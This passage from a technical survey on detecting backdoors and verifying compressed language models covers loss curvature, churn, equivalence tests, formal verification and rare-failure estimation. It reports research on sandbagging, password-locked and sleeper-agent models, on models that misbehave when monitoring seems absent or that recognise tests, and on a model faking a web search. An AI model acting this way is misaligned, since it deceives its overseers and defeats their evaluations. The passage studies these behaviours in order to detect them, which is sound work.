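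If a backdoor mostly uses weights that have little effect on ordinary outputs, even an exact calculation of local volume would miss it. Small networks have many directions in weight space along which changes have little effect on ordinary outputs. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, calculated how each change to the starting weights of a 4,810-weight digit classifier would alter its final weights. Along about 3,000 independent directions, the change remained almost the same after training.

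Moving the trained weights along these directions had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test digits. On images of random noise, it had about as much effect as moving them in other directions, and the large difference between directions also disappeared on digits with inverted colours. Nearly two thirds of the directions therefore mattered mainly for inputs far from the usual ones. But training had left the weights along these directions at roughly their random starting values. A backdoor comes from examples that do change the weights, so the experiment shows that these directions could hold hidden behaviour, but not that a backdoor would use them.

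Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that a stealthy mechanism must concentrate in *flat* directions, where weights can change with little effect on ordinary loss. They reason that a mechanism in directions that strongly affect ordinary predictions would lower ordinary accuracy, and a standard evaluation would probably catch it. They confirmed this concentration in a toy model, but say that complete separation between the two sets of directions is too strong an assumption for real networks. A measure based on ordinary inputs would have to detect whatever overlap remains.

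Averaging over the data can hide a behaviour even when the data include it, as memorised text shows. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that the loss on a memorised example rises steeply when certain weights change. Those weights differ between examples, so changing them raises the average loss less steeply than changing the weights that every example relies on.

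Merullo and colleagues found this pattern in a language model with 7 billion weights. In one layer, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Removing flat components suppressed recitation, even of passages the researchers had not targeted, but also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts. Flatness on average is therefore a sign that a component is used narrowly, which is also common for components that support harmless abilities.

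### Attempts to detect hidden behaviour

Studies disagree on whether backdoored networks are sharper or flatter than clean ones. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that the loss surface, measured on training samples that include the poisoned ones, is much sharper around a backdoored model than around a clean one. In *CLIBE* (2024), a study of text classifiers, backdoored models looked flatter than clean ones after the researchers had perturbed both. The two procedures differ too much for a direct comparison, but anyone designing a detector needs to know which difference to look for.

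The most direct test of local volume gave a negative result. It used a benchmark from *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) that consists of 36 copies of the language model LLaMA-13B, fine-tuned to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half always choose harmless actions, and the other half misbehave when the scenario suggests that nobody will catch them, for example because monitoring has failed. The task is to identify the misbehaving model in a pair using only prompts that both models answer the same way.

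Clymer and colleagues got 98% of the 324 pairs right by adding random noise to the numbers passing through one layer. The noise made the misbehaving models much more likely to choose harmful actions and had relatively little effect on the others. Comparing the models' confidence without noise got 64% of the pairs right. Hidden behaviour can therefore be detected on inputs that don't normally produce it, at least when it is as broad as this.

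In 2025, EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed their estimator, tried local volume on models from this benchmark. Noise in the activations again separated the two kinds of model. Noise in the weights, whose effect local volume measures, changed the misbehaving models slightly less than the harmless ones. It was a mediocre detector whether they took a smaller or a larger change as the sign of misbehaviour, and restricting the noise to the same layer didn't help. One possible reason is that the activation noise worked only when it was large. Local volume uses changes small enough to keep the average divergence at a value such as 0.01 nats, and these may be too small to overcome whatever suppresses the hidden response.

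EleutherAI also calculated a volume for each input to see whether anomalous inputs had smaller ones. They measured detection by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Treating small volume as a sign of an anomaly gave an AUROC of 0.380, so anomalous inputs tended to have larger volumes. Reversing the rule would give 0.62, still well below the 0.762 of the best method based on activations. In earlier experiments, the volume around random networks did not shrink as expected when EleutherAI added layers or enlarged the weights, and it predicted little about how networks learned. They decided not to pursue the approach further.

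The hidden behaviours that noise has revealed are mostly ones the network has to suppress on ordinary inputs. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) studies *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Some of its models answer well only when the prompt contains a password. Adding noise made sandbagging models more accurate and ordinary models less accurate. A password-locked model has to suppress its ability on every question without the password, like the weight b in the two-weight example. A backdoor that only adds a response to a rare string may have nothing to suppress.

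Changing the weights is much more informative once the unusual input is available. Lyons Keenan and colleagues sample many weight settings near the trained ones, with the technique used to estimate learning coefficients, and record how the loss on each input varies. If the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs, the network is probably using the same mechanism for both. In language models with three kinds of backdoor, including one trained to disguise its internal activity, the method detected inputs that triggered the backdoor with an AUROC of at least 0.98. It could catch a backdoor as it fires in a released model, but it can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor, because it needs an input that contains the trigger.

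A 2026 benchmark tests what a developer can learn before that happens. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models and found it easy to tell that something was odd. Many of the models were unusually easy to manipulate with ordinary attacks, and their accuracy on a test of truthfulness shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points compared with clean fine-tuning. On three other tests, the change was mostly close to zero. These side effects support the idea that behaviours share weights, but they come from crude fine-tuning, and Hughes and colleagues think developers would never release models damaged in this way.

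They also tried a score based on curvature, which measures how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusals. Combined with a measure of refusal itself, it recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while two gradient-based searches never found it. But this method tests candidate tokens one by one and requires the defender to know what the backdoor does. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

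Other methods may need only inputs close to the trigger. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* ranks groups of ten prompts by how badly the imitating model matches the original. In one case, prompts about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above average without setting off the backdoor. This approach is more promising for triggers that have a meaning than for random strings, which have no related topics to try.

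### An experiment that could decide the matter

Clymer and colleagues' rule of using only prompts on which the models behave alike is a good basis for a decisive test. Researchers could train 100 networks with narrow backdoors and 100 without, each from a different random seed. The clean networks would need as much extra training as the backdoored ones, but on harmless examples, so that extra training alone could not cause a difference in description length. The tester would then receive one network at a time, without a matching network for comparison, and measure its description length on ordinary inputs.

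The difference in description length between backdoored and clean networks has to be large compared with the variation among clean networks. If the lengths in both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s, the averages must be about 3.3s apart to catch 95% of the backdoored networks while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. If s were 10,000 bits, a backdoor would have to add about 33,000 bits. Scherlis and Belrose compared only one poisoned network with one normal network, so their experiment gives no estimate of s.

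The backdoor triggers should range from a single random string to a broad condition such as poor monitoring, and some backdoors should come from an attacker who trains the network to keep its measured description length normal. Detecting the random-string triggers in new architectures, without a clean twin for comparison, would show that the hope is justified for narrow triggers. If the measure detected only the broad conditions, a normal length would not indicate whether a network had a password-like trigger.

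## How much can testing on sampled inputs establish about a compressed model?

A developer who has both an original model and its compressed copy can run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Suppose the inputs are n independent draws from P, and the two models disagree on a share p of inputs under P. The chance that they agree on every draw is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

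p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the compressed model agrees with the original on all 1,000 test prompts, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 cases in 10 million queries. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million prompts without a disagreement. One disagreement in n prompts raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The bound holds for any two models, however large, but only if the test inputs are drawn independently. A thousand token positions from two long documents don't count as 1,000 independent draws, and neither do 1,000 rewordings of one question. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from P, so it may not hold if people send the released model different kinds of prompts.

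For compressed language models, a clean run is rare in the first place, because compression often changes answers even when accuracy stays the same.

### Changed answers behind an unchanged score

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the practice of counting the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a model is compressed. They call these changes "flips", and the share of answers that flip is the churn. They applied six quantization methods to Llama 2 and Yi models and tested the compressed copies on seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

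Gains and losses in correct answers nearly cancel because compression changes wrong answers more easily than right ones. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, Llama-2-70B's top two options differed in probability by 0.76 on average when its answer was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

If the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, then at those rates the copy loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become right by chance, the copy gains 18 right answers. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues report that usually more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right, which brings the gains closer to the losses.

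These models are now old, but the pattern has persisted. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons from two sources, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models had 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points.

| Source | Comparisons | Median churn | Median change in accuracy |
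|---|---|---|---|
| Community copies of models from 2023 | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points |
| One vendor's copies of Llama-3.1 | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points |

The newer copies changed about a third as many answers as the older ones, but the ratio of churn to the change in accuracy was 5.2 in both groups. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the copy got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly and 34 right that the original had missed.

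Some of this churn may not come from compression. Singh raised one unchanged model's accuracy on a maths benchmark from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from its text. Restarting a model or processing its prompts in different batches can also change answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that measures how often answers change without quantization and attributes only the excess to quantization. The public records aren't corrected in this way. They also reflect what people chose to upload, so the 12% isn't an estimate for compression in general.

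### Testing for equivalence

Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally good, because a small enough test will never find one. An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the difference is small. The tester first declares a *margin* m, the largest change in accuracy that would be acceptable, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run both models on the same n questions. Score a question +1 if only the copy gets it right, −1 if only the original does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy.
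2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for that average.
3. Accept equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −m and m. This amounts to passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of m or more and one against a gain of m or more.

If the true change is zero, the variance of a question's score equals the churn c, because the squared score is 1 when exactly one model is right and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is therefore √(c/n). Singh uses this to calculate how many questions a test needs:

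n = c (1.645 + 0.842)² / m².

The 1.645 sets the 5% error rate. The 0.842 is meant to give two equally accurate models an 80% chance of passing.

Singh's worked case compares two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B with each other, not with the original. GPTQ produced one copy. The other came from AWQ, which uses calibration data to find the weights that most need protection from rounding. On 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their average accuracies over five calibration samples were 74.28% and 73.70%. That gap of 0.58 points conceals much larger differences, since only the GPTQ copy was right on 9.12% of questions and only the AWQ copy on 8.54%. Churn was 17.66%, so a margin of 2 points requires

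n = 0.1766 × 2.487² / 0.02² ≈ 2,730 questions.

With 1,000 questions, a single pair of copies could not have passed, because even identical scores would have given a 90% interval extending about 2.2 points either way.

However, the formula requires too few questions. It gives two equally accurate models an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test, but they have to pass both. With 2,730 questions, they would pass both only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 3,780 questions.

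The number of questions needed depends on churn and the margin, and difficulty matters only through its effect on churn. By Singh's formula, a 2-point margin typically requires 2,164 questions on MMLU but 749 on GPQA, a harder set of science questions on which compression changed fewer results. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number needed on MMLU to 8,656.

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. The 16 eligible claims came from method papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None had a margin stated in advance or question-by-question results released for the tasks it relied on. Five gave too little information to be assessed.

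Of the other 11, ten had used enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, and the GPTQ paper fell slightly short, with 1,838 questions when it needed 2,010. These results rely on estimates of churn from the public records, because none of the claims included a churn figure. The corrected requirement is also 39% higher, so fewer than ten may have had enough. Still, most of these evaluations were not obviously too small. Readers lack a stated standard and the data to check whether an evaluation meets it, and a file of question-by-question results is easy to publish.

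### A ranking that depends on the calibration sample

The comparison of GPTQ and AWQ was part of a larger experiment on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Singh compressed each model five times with each method. Each time, he gave both methods the same 128 passages, newly drawn from one collection of web text. Testing on MMLU and GSM8K gave eight cases, and in five of them the method that did better with one sample did worse with another. Researchers disagree about how much the source of calibration text matters, but these reversals occurred with a single source.

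The MMLU results are stronger evidence than the GSM8K results. On MMLU, changing the calibration sample moved accuracy by 1.6 to 5.9 times as much as expected from the limited number of questions, and the ranking of the methods reversed in two of four cases. The other three reversals were on GSM8K, where the average gap between the methods was too small to detect with 1,000 questions. Averaging over all five samples made the ranking much steadier, and in six of the eight cases it rarely changed when Singh resampled the data.

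A developer who compresses a model once may therefore choose the worse method by chance. A test result also applies only to the file tested. If someone later repeats the compression with a new sample, the new file must be tested separately, even if the first was tested at the precision that will be deployed.

### What a passed test leaves open

An equivalence test bounds the net change in average accuracy. A compressed copy could fail every question on a topic that makes up 1% of the benchmark and still be within a 2-point margin, so with enough questions it would probably pass the test.

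Scoring answers as right or wrong also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. In Singh's worked case, 28.7% of the answers differed between the two copies, but only 17.66% differed in correctness. In the other 11%, the copies gave different wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues did not count such changes as flips, and doing so would have raised their counts on multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40%. Such changes may not matter for a maths score, but one wrong answer to a medical question can be far more dangerous than another.

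A maths benchmark typically scores only the final number, so two answers marked right can still differ in their reasoning. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in short conversations, compressed copies with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, even where benchmark accuracy had held up.

The same formula works for any yes-or-no result besides correctness, such as whether the model refuses a request. The conclusion would still cover only the distribution from which the tester sampled the prompts. If a compressed copy has lost or gained a response to a 64-bit password, no realistic number of ordinary prompts will reveal the change.

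### Proofs that cover a whole region

Formal verification avoids sampling. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a region,

where f is the original network and f̂ the compressed copy. The region might be every image within three brightness levels of a given photograph. This is the tolerance in the all-input length, with the region as the domain.

The obvious method is to bound each network's output separately and subtract, but the result is usually far too loose. Take the row of four weights, 0.70, −0.32, 0.04 and −0.58, and its quantized copy, 0.70, −0.30, 0 and −0.60, and let each input range from 0 to 1. The original's output lies between −0.90 and 0.74, and the copy's between −0.90 and 0.70. From those ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 1.64. Subtracting the weights first gives

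f(x) − f̂(x) = −0.02x₂ + 0.04x₃ + 0.02x₄,

which always lies between −0.02 and 0.06. The proof then covers the common input A = (1, 0, 1, 1) but not the rare input B = (0, 5, 0, 0), which lies outside the region.

In a network with several layers, the verifier has to track the difference from one layer to the next. If x enters a layer of the original and x̂ enters the same layer of the copy, then

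Wx − Ŵx̂ = Ŵ(x − x̂) + (W − Ŵ)x.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of rounding this layer's weights. A ReLU neuron whose input stays positive in both networks across the region passes the difference on unchanged, and one whose input stays negative in both removes it. If the sign can vary, the verifier encloses the ReLU function between straight lines, which loosens the bound.

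*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extended this method to networks that round the numbers passing between layers as well as the weights. In its small example, rounding the weights alone changes the output by at most 0.044 across the region, and rounding both changes it by up to 0.067. If the layer-by-layer bound isn't tight enough, the program turns the question into an exact optimisation problem for a solver. If the solver finishes in time, it either proves the limit or finds an input that violates it. The tests used networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, for reading digits and warning aircraft of collisions.

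No known algorithm can quickly decide, for every pair of ReLU networks, whether their outputs stay within ε of each other. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that this problem is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to check once found, but proving that none exists can be very hard. They proved that deciding whether two classifiers always choose the same label is also coNP-complete.

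Tracking differences between the original and compressed networks made proofs about numerical outputs much faster. It didn't help with proofs about labels, because a tiny difference can decide a near tie. A weaker guarantee that covers only confident classifications leaves out these near ties, and it could be proved over larger parts of the input space. The experiments used pruned networks. *MUC-G4* (2025) instead reuses parts of a proof about the original network to check a compressed copy. More of the proof carried over to quantized copies than to pruned ones, but the method was still slow.

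Allowing some exceptions also makes verification easier. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) certify that the copy stays within ε on at least a stated share of the region. They argue that a negligible chance of failure shouldn't disqualify an efficient network. But measuring a share requires a distribution over the region, typically a uniform one, so the guarantee again permits large errors on rare inputs.

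The certified share can also be much too low. In the paper's one-dimensional example, its formula guarantees that the difference is within tolerance on 23.6% of inputs, while an older formula guarantees 13.9%. A direct calculation from the same bounds gives at least 78%.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition for verifiers, which included networks with up to 138 million weights. The largest is an image classifier, and some of its tests alter only one pixel. The vision transformer benchmark uses networks with 68,000 to 76,000 weights and simplified normalisation. The best program proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182.

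Those are the sizes of the networks entered, and the verifiers did not settle every question about them. Most of the properties also concern a single network, such as whether its label for an image stays the same when the image changes slightly, rather than the difference between two networks. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

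For some small control systems, the region can include every state the system is allowed to enter. One benchmark uses regions like this for networks with 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six inputs. A proof over such a region needs no input distribution and covers every input within the system's limits, including rare ones.

Language models are much harder. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a vector for the current token, the *query*, by a vector for the earlier token, the *key*. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proved that when both can vary, finding the largest possible change in the head's output is NP-hard, even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact maximum efficiently.

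Ataei tested a new bounding method on every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and typically got bounds four to twenty times tighter than standard ones. But each bound covers only one head, and a proof about the whole model would have to combine all 144 heads with the other layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates through several layers for models up to about GPT-2's scale, but these certificates concern a model's internal workings, not its agreement with a compressed copy.

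Llama-3.3-70B has about 500 times as many weights as the largest network in the competition, so a proof that it matches its 4-bit copy seems far off. Verification may be starting to reach larger models, though, since Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on verifying large GPT models.

Text also makes it harder to choose the region. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a verifier that can only query the model can't check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. A verifier can instead cover a list of word substitutions in a known prompt, but then it checks only the listed variants. It can also cover small changes to the numbers that represent each token, but most of the results don't correspond to any text a user could type.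 A complete proof over either region can still leave out a prompt unlike any the tester started with.

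## Which input distribution matters for safety?

A test or proof covers only the inputs that somebody chose for it, so any claim that a compressed model is safe depends on that choice. Developers and researchers use five main input distributions.

| Inputs | Claim they can support | How testers get them | How the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The copy behaves like the original on the kind of text the original learned from | Draw random passages from the training set or similar web text | Users' requests differ from training text, and rare abilities barely affect the average |
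| Evaluation prompts | The copy does well on these questions, or on similar ones | Write them, generate them with a model, or collect prompts that made earlier models fail | The score doesn't give the failure rate in use, and the model may recognise the test |
| Expected deployment traffic | Failures happen at about this rate in ordinary use | Sample recent conversations with an earlier model | Use changes after release, and a sample misses very rare failures |
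| Inputs an adversary picks | This attacker, with this budget, found no failure | Let people or programs search for failures | A different attacker may succeed |
| Every input in a stated domain | No input in the domain causes an error above the tolerance | Sampling is not enough, so they need a proof | Proofs don't yet reach large language models, and inputs outside the domain may fail |

Engineers who compress models mostly rely on training data or similar web text. A model compressed this way can keep its common sense but lose its ability to write code. Engineers who verify small control systems can sometimes cover every input.

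Developers' safety reports rely heavily on evaluation prompts. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that a single score might measure either how well a model does on one fixed set of questions or how well it would do on the larger population of similar ones. Neither measures how often the model will fail in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the safety report for that model, warns that its error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", because OpenAI built the prompts around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well.

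### Deployment traffic as a test

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether deployment traffic at OpenAI could be used to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used a grading model to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the predicted rates with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

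When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Prompts selected because they had previously caused misbehaviour predicted it only 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcome, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

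Traditional tests are also easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it classified 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of production conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results won't carry over to ordinary use.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the production system, probably because they generated replies with different software. If the test environment had matched production, the largest error for any misbehaviour would have been a factor of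 about 2.5. The mismatch between systems was therefore a bigger problem than the use of slightly outdated prompts. Testing a full-precision model and releasing a compressed one risks the same kind of error.

Deployment traffic also misses rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as an addition to targeted evaluations and *red-teaming*, in which testers search for failures. Outside researchers can run a less accurate version on public conversations. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

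### Moving a guarantee to another distribution

Let P be the distribution of test inputs, Q the distribution after release and d(x) the distortion on input x. If every input that can occur under Q can also occur under P, then

E_Q[d] = Σ Q(x) d(x) = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · d(x) ≤ R · E_P[d],

where R is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) for any input. The second step multiplies and divides each term by P(x), and the last replaces every ratio with the largest one.

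Suppose questions about drug interactions make up 1 in 100,000 of the test inputs. After release, a pharmacy chain adopts the model and they become 1 in 100, though the mix of drug-interaction questions stays the same. R is 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000, so an average distortion of 0.01 nats in testing guarantees only that the average in deployment is at most 10 nats. A distortion of 10 nats can reduce a label's probability from 1 to about 1 in 22,000, so the guarantee is practically worthless.

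The deployment average reaches 10 nats only if the whole test average comes from drug questions, at 1,000 nats each. If distortion is capped at 20 nats per input, the deployment average is at most about 0.21 nats. Even then, the copy could get every drug question badly wrong, at 20 nats each, and add only 0.0002 nats to the test average. A random sample of 100,000 test inputs has a 37% chance of containing no drug questions.

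The inequality also works for failure rates, with d(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If three million test prompts drawn from P produce no failures, the failure rate under P is at most about one in a million by the 3/n rule. If R is 1,000, the failure rate under Q is then at most about one in a thousand.

A tester who can't predict Q can reduce R by spreading the test inputs more evenly. If P gives equal probability to 100 kinds of request, R is at most 100 for any mixture of those kinds, as long as the inputs within each kind keep the same relative frequencies. An average of 0.01 nats under P then guarantees an average of at most 1 nat under Q. This bound doesn't cover kinds of request that the tester left out.

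### Why the bound fails against an adversary

An adversary can study the model and then send the same input every time. Q then gives that input a probability of 1, so R is at least 1 divided by the input's probability under P. For a random 64-bit password, R is about 2 × 10¹⁹, which makes the bound useless. If the input can't occur under P, there is no bound. Only a tolerance that holds on every input, as in the all-input length, protects against any Q the adversary might choose.

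A small failure rate under P gives little protection from an attacker who has information to guide the search for failures. An attacker who draws a million inputs at random from P has at most a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that affects one input in a billion, but attackers rarely search at random. In experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, an attack with access to the weights found a sensitive direction within 6 steps.

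Another approach is to check the error on each input as it arrives. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) does this for the numbers that a language model's attention heads store about earlier tokens. The system rounds these numbers to 8 or 4 bits, checks limits on the resulting error, and switches to higher precision when a check fails. Without the checks, rounding reduced accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text from 39–66% to 5–10%. The checks restored accuracy to the unrounded model's level. The same rounding barely changed perplexity, and the checks rarely triggered the fallback in that test.

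Such a check needs no input distribution and also works on inputs an adversary picks. However, it limits the error in only one part of the computation, and it can't help if the original model responds badly to the input.

### Harms that add up and harms that happen once

Whether good average performance is enough depends on how much harm a failure does. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small group of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. The developer must also be able to collect new data and retrain the system before the damage becomes serious. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while before it adapts.

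Christiano's formal version considers T decisions. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from one. The goal is to lose no more in total, compared with a well-behaved system, than a constant times

ρ k √T.

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of about ρk/√T. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, the average loss is about 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.001 after ten billion. If one decision can lose a million, the average loss after ten billion decisions could still be 1,000. Christiano can justify the √T only for learning problems simpler than training neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

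A slightly worse translation or a wrong film recommendation fits this description, and a deployment average is a sensible measure of such harms. But a compressed model may not meet the retraining condition. If people have downloaded it to their phones, the developer may be unable to replace it quickly, which makes k large. If owners never install updates, the loss has no such limit.

For harms where a single failure is too many, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one failure in N uses,

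1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is the failure rate. A rate of one in a million sounds low, but over 10 million uses it makes a failure almost certain. Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% requires a rate of about one in a billion, and showing this by random testing would take about 3 billion prompts without a failure.

Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and says that only the first has a clear definition so far. A situation can be unsafe even if each decision in it has low stakes. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps. Things could still go badly wrong there if people can't understand what each step does.

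One commenter on the post argued that existing techniques are good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved. Another questioned how much the assumption helps, because the training signal still has to be right in each new situation, even if the model has time to adapt. The same commenter wondered whether the assumption might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. These objections concern how to train a model. The case for judging a compressed copy by a deployment average requires only that individual errors do little harm and that someone notices and corrects them in time.

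### Weighting inputs by harm

Between these extremes, a tester can weight each input by the harm that a failure would cause. If f(x) is the chance of failure on input x and h(x) is the harm, the expected harm per use is

H = Σ Q(x) f(x) h(x).

This is the same as measuring the failure rate on test inputs drawn in proportion to Q(x) h(x), then multiplying it by the average of h under Q. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is about medication, and a failure on one of these does 10,000 times as much harm as a failure on any other request. Medication requests then make up 91% of the harm-weighted test. If a failure on them does only 100 times as much harm, they make up 9%.

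Counting errors on some inputs more heavily can also guide compression. In the example where a layer computes 0.9x + 5z, the method minimised the average error by removing the weight of 5, because z was active in only 1 case in 10,000. If errors count about 335 times as much when z is active, the method keeps the weight of 5 and removes the weight of 0.9 instead.

Nobody knows h beforehand. If every guess is at least a tenth of the true value, the true expected harm is at most ten times the estimate. But a harm that nobody thought of gets a weight of zero, which no correction factor can fix. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists characteristics of harms that would justify a large weight, such as being hard to reverse or needing only a few people to trigger, but assigns them no numbers. And if one harm is so bad that no number of ordinary successes could compensate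 for it, weighting stops being useful and the requirement again has to hold on every input.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Random sampling can't measure a failure rate far below 1/n with n prompts. *Importance sampling* draws prompts from a different distribution q, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the change:

Pr_p[failure] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1(failure on x)].

Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 10 million under p, and each failing prompt is a million times as likely under q. About 100 of 1,000 prompts drawn from q then fail. Each failure is weighted by one millionth, so the estimated probability of failure under p is 100 × 10⁻⁶/1,000, or 1 in 10 million.

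Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways of estimating the probability that a model outputs a particular token when that output is rare. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight prompt distributions, including random Spanish words and pieces of Python code. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution, and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 model runs, so random sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

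Two versions of importance sampling gave the best estimates. One changes the probability of each token in the prompt separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changes a prompt one token at a time, taking the rest of the prompt into account, and did better on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton also tested *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the probability of failure from the network's internal values without finding a prompt that causes it. The better version splits these values into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so that n samples give n² artificial combinations. This version was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the method because searching for inputs that cause failure can be hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly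 find an input that produces a given hash, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash occurs.

They suggest using such methods on a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested. The tester would choose a P broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe under P. This makes R finite, but R could be enormous, so the estimate would have to be accurate for extremely small probabilities. The experiments were much simpler than this proposed use, covering only single-token outputs and prompts whose tokens were drawn independently.

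Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use small tests to forecast how a model will behave over many more queries. A model may give different answers to the same query, so each query has an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to predict the score of the most dangerous query in a larger sample.

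In their main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and the researchers measured how likely each query was to elicit a specific harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

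However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if the 72% refers to the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

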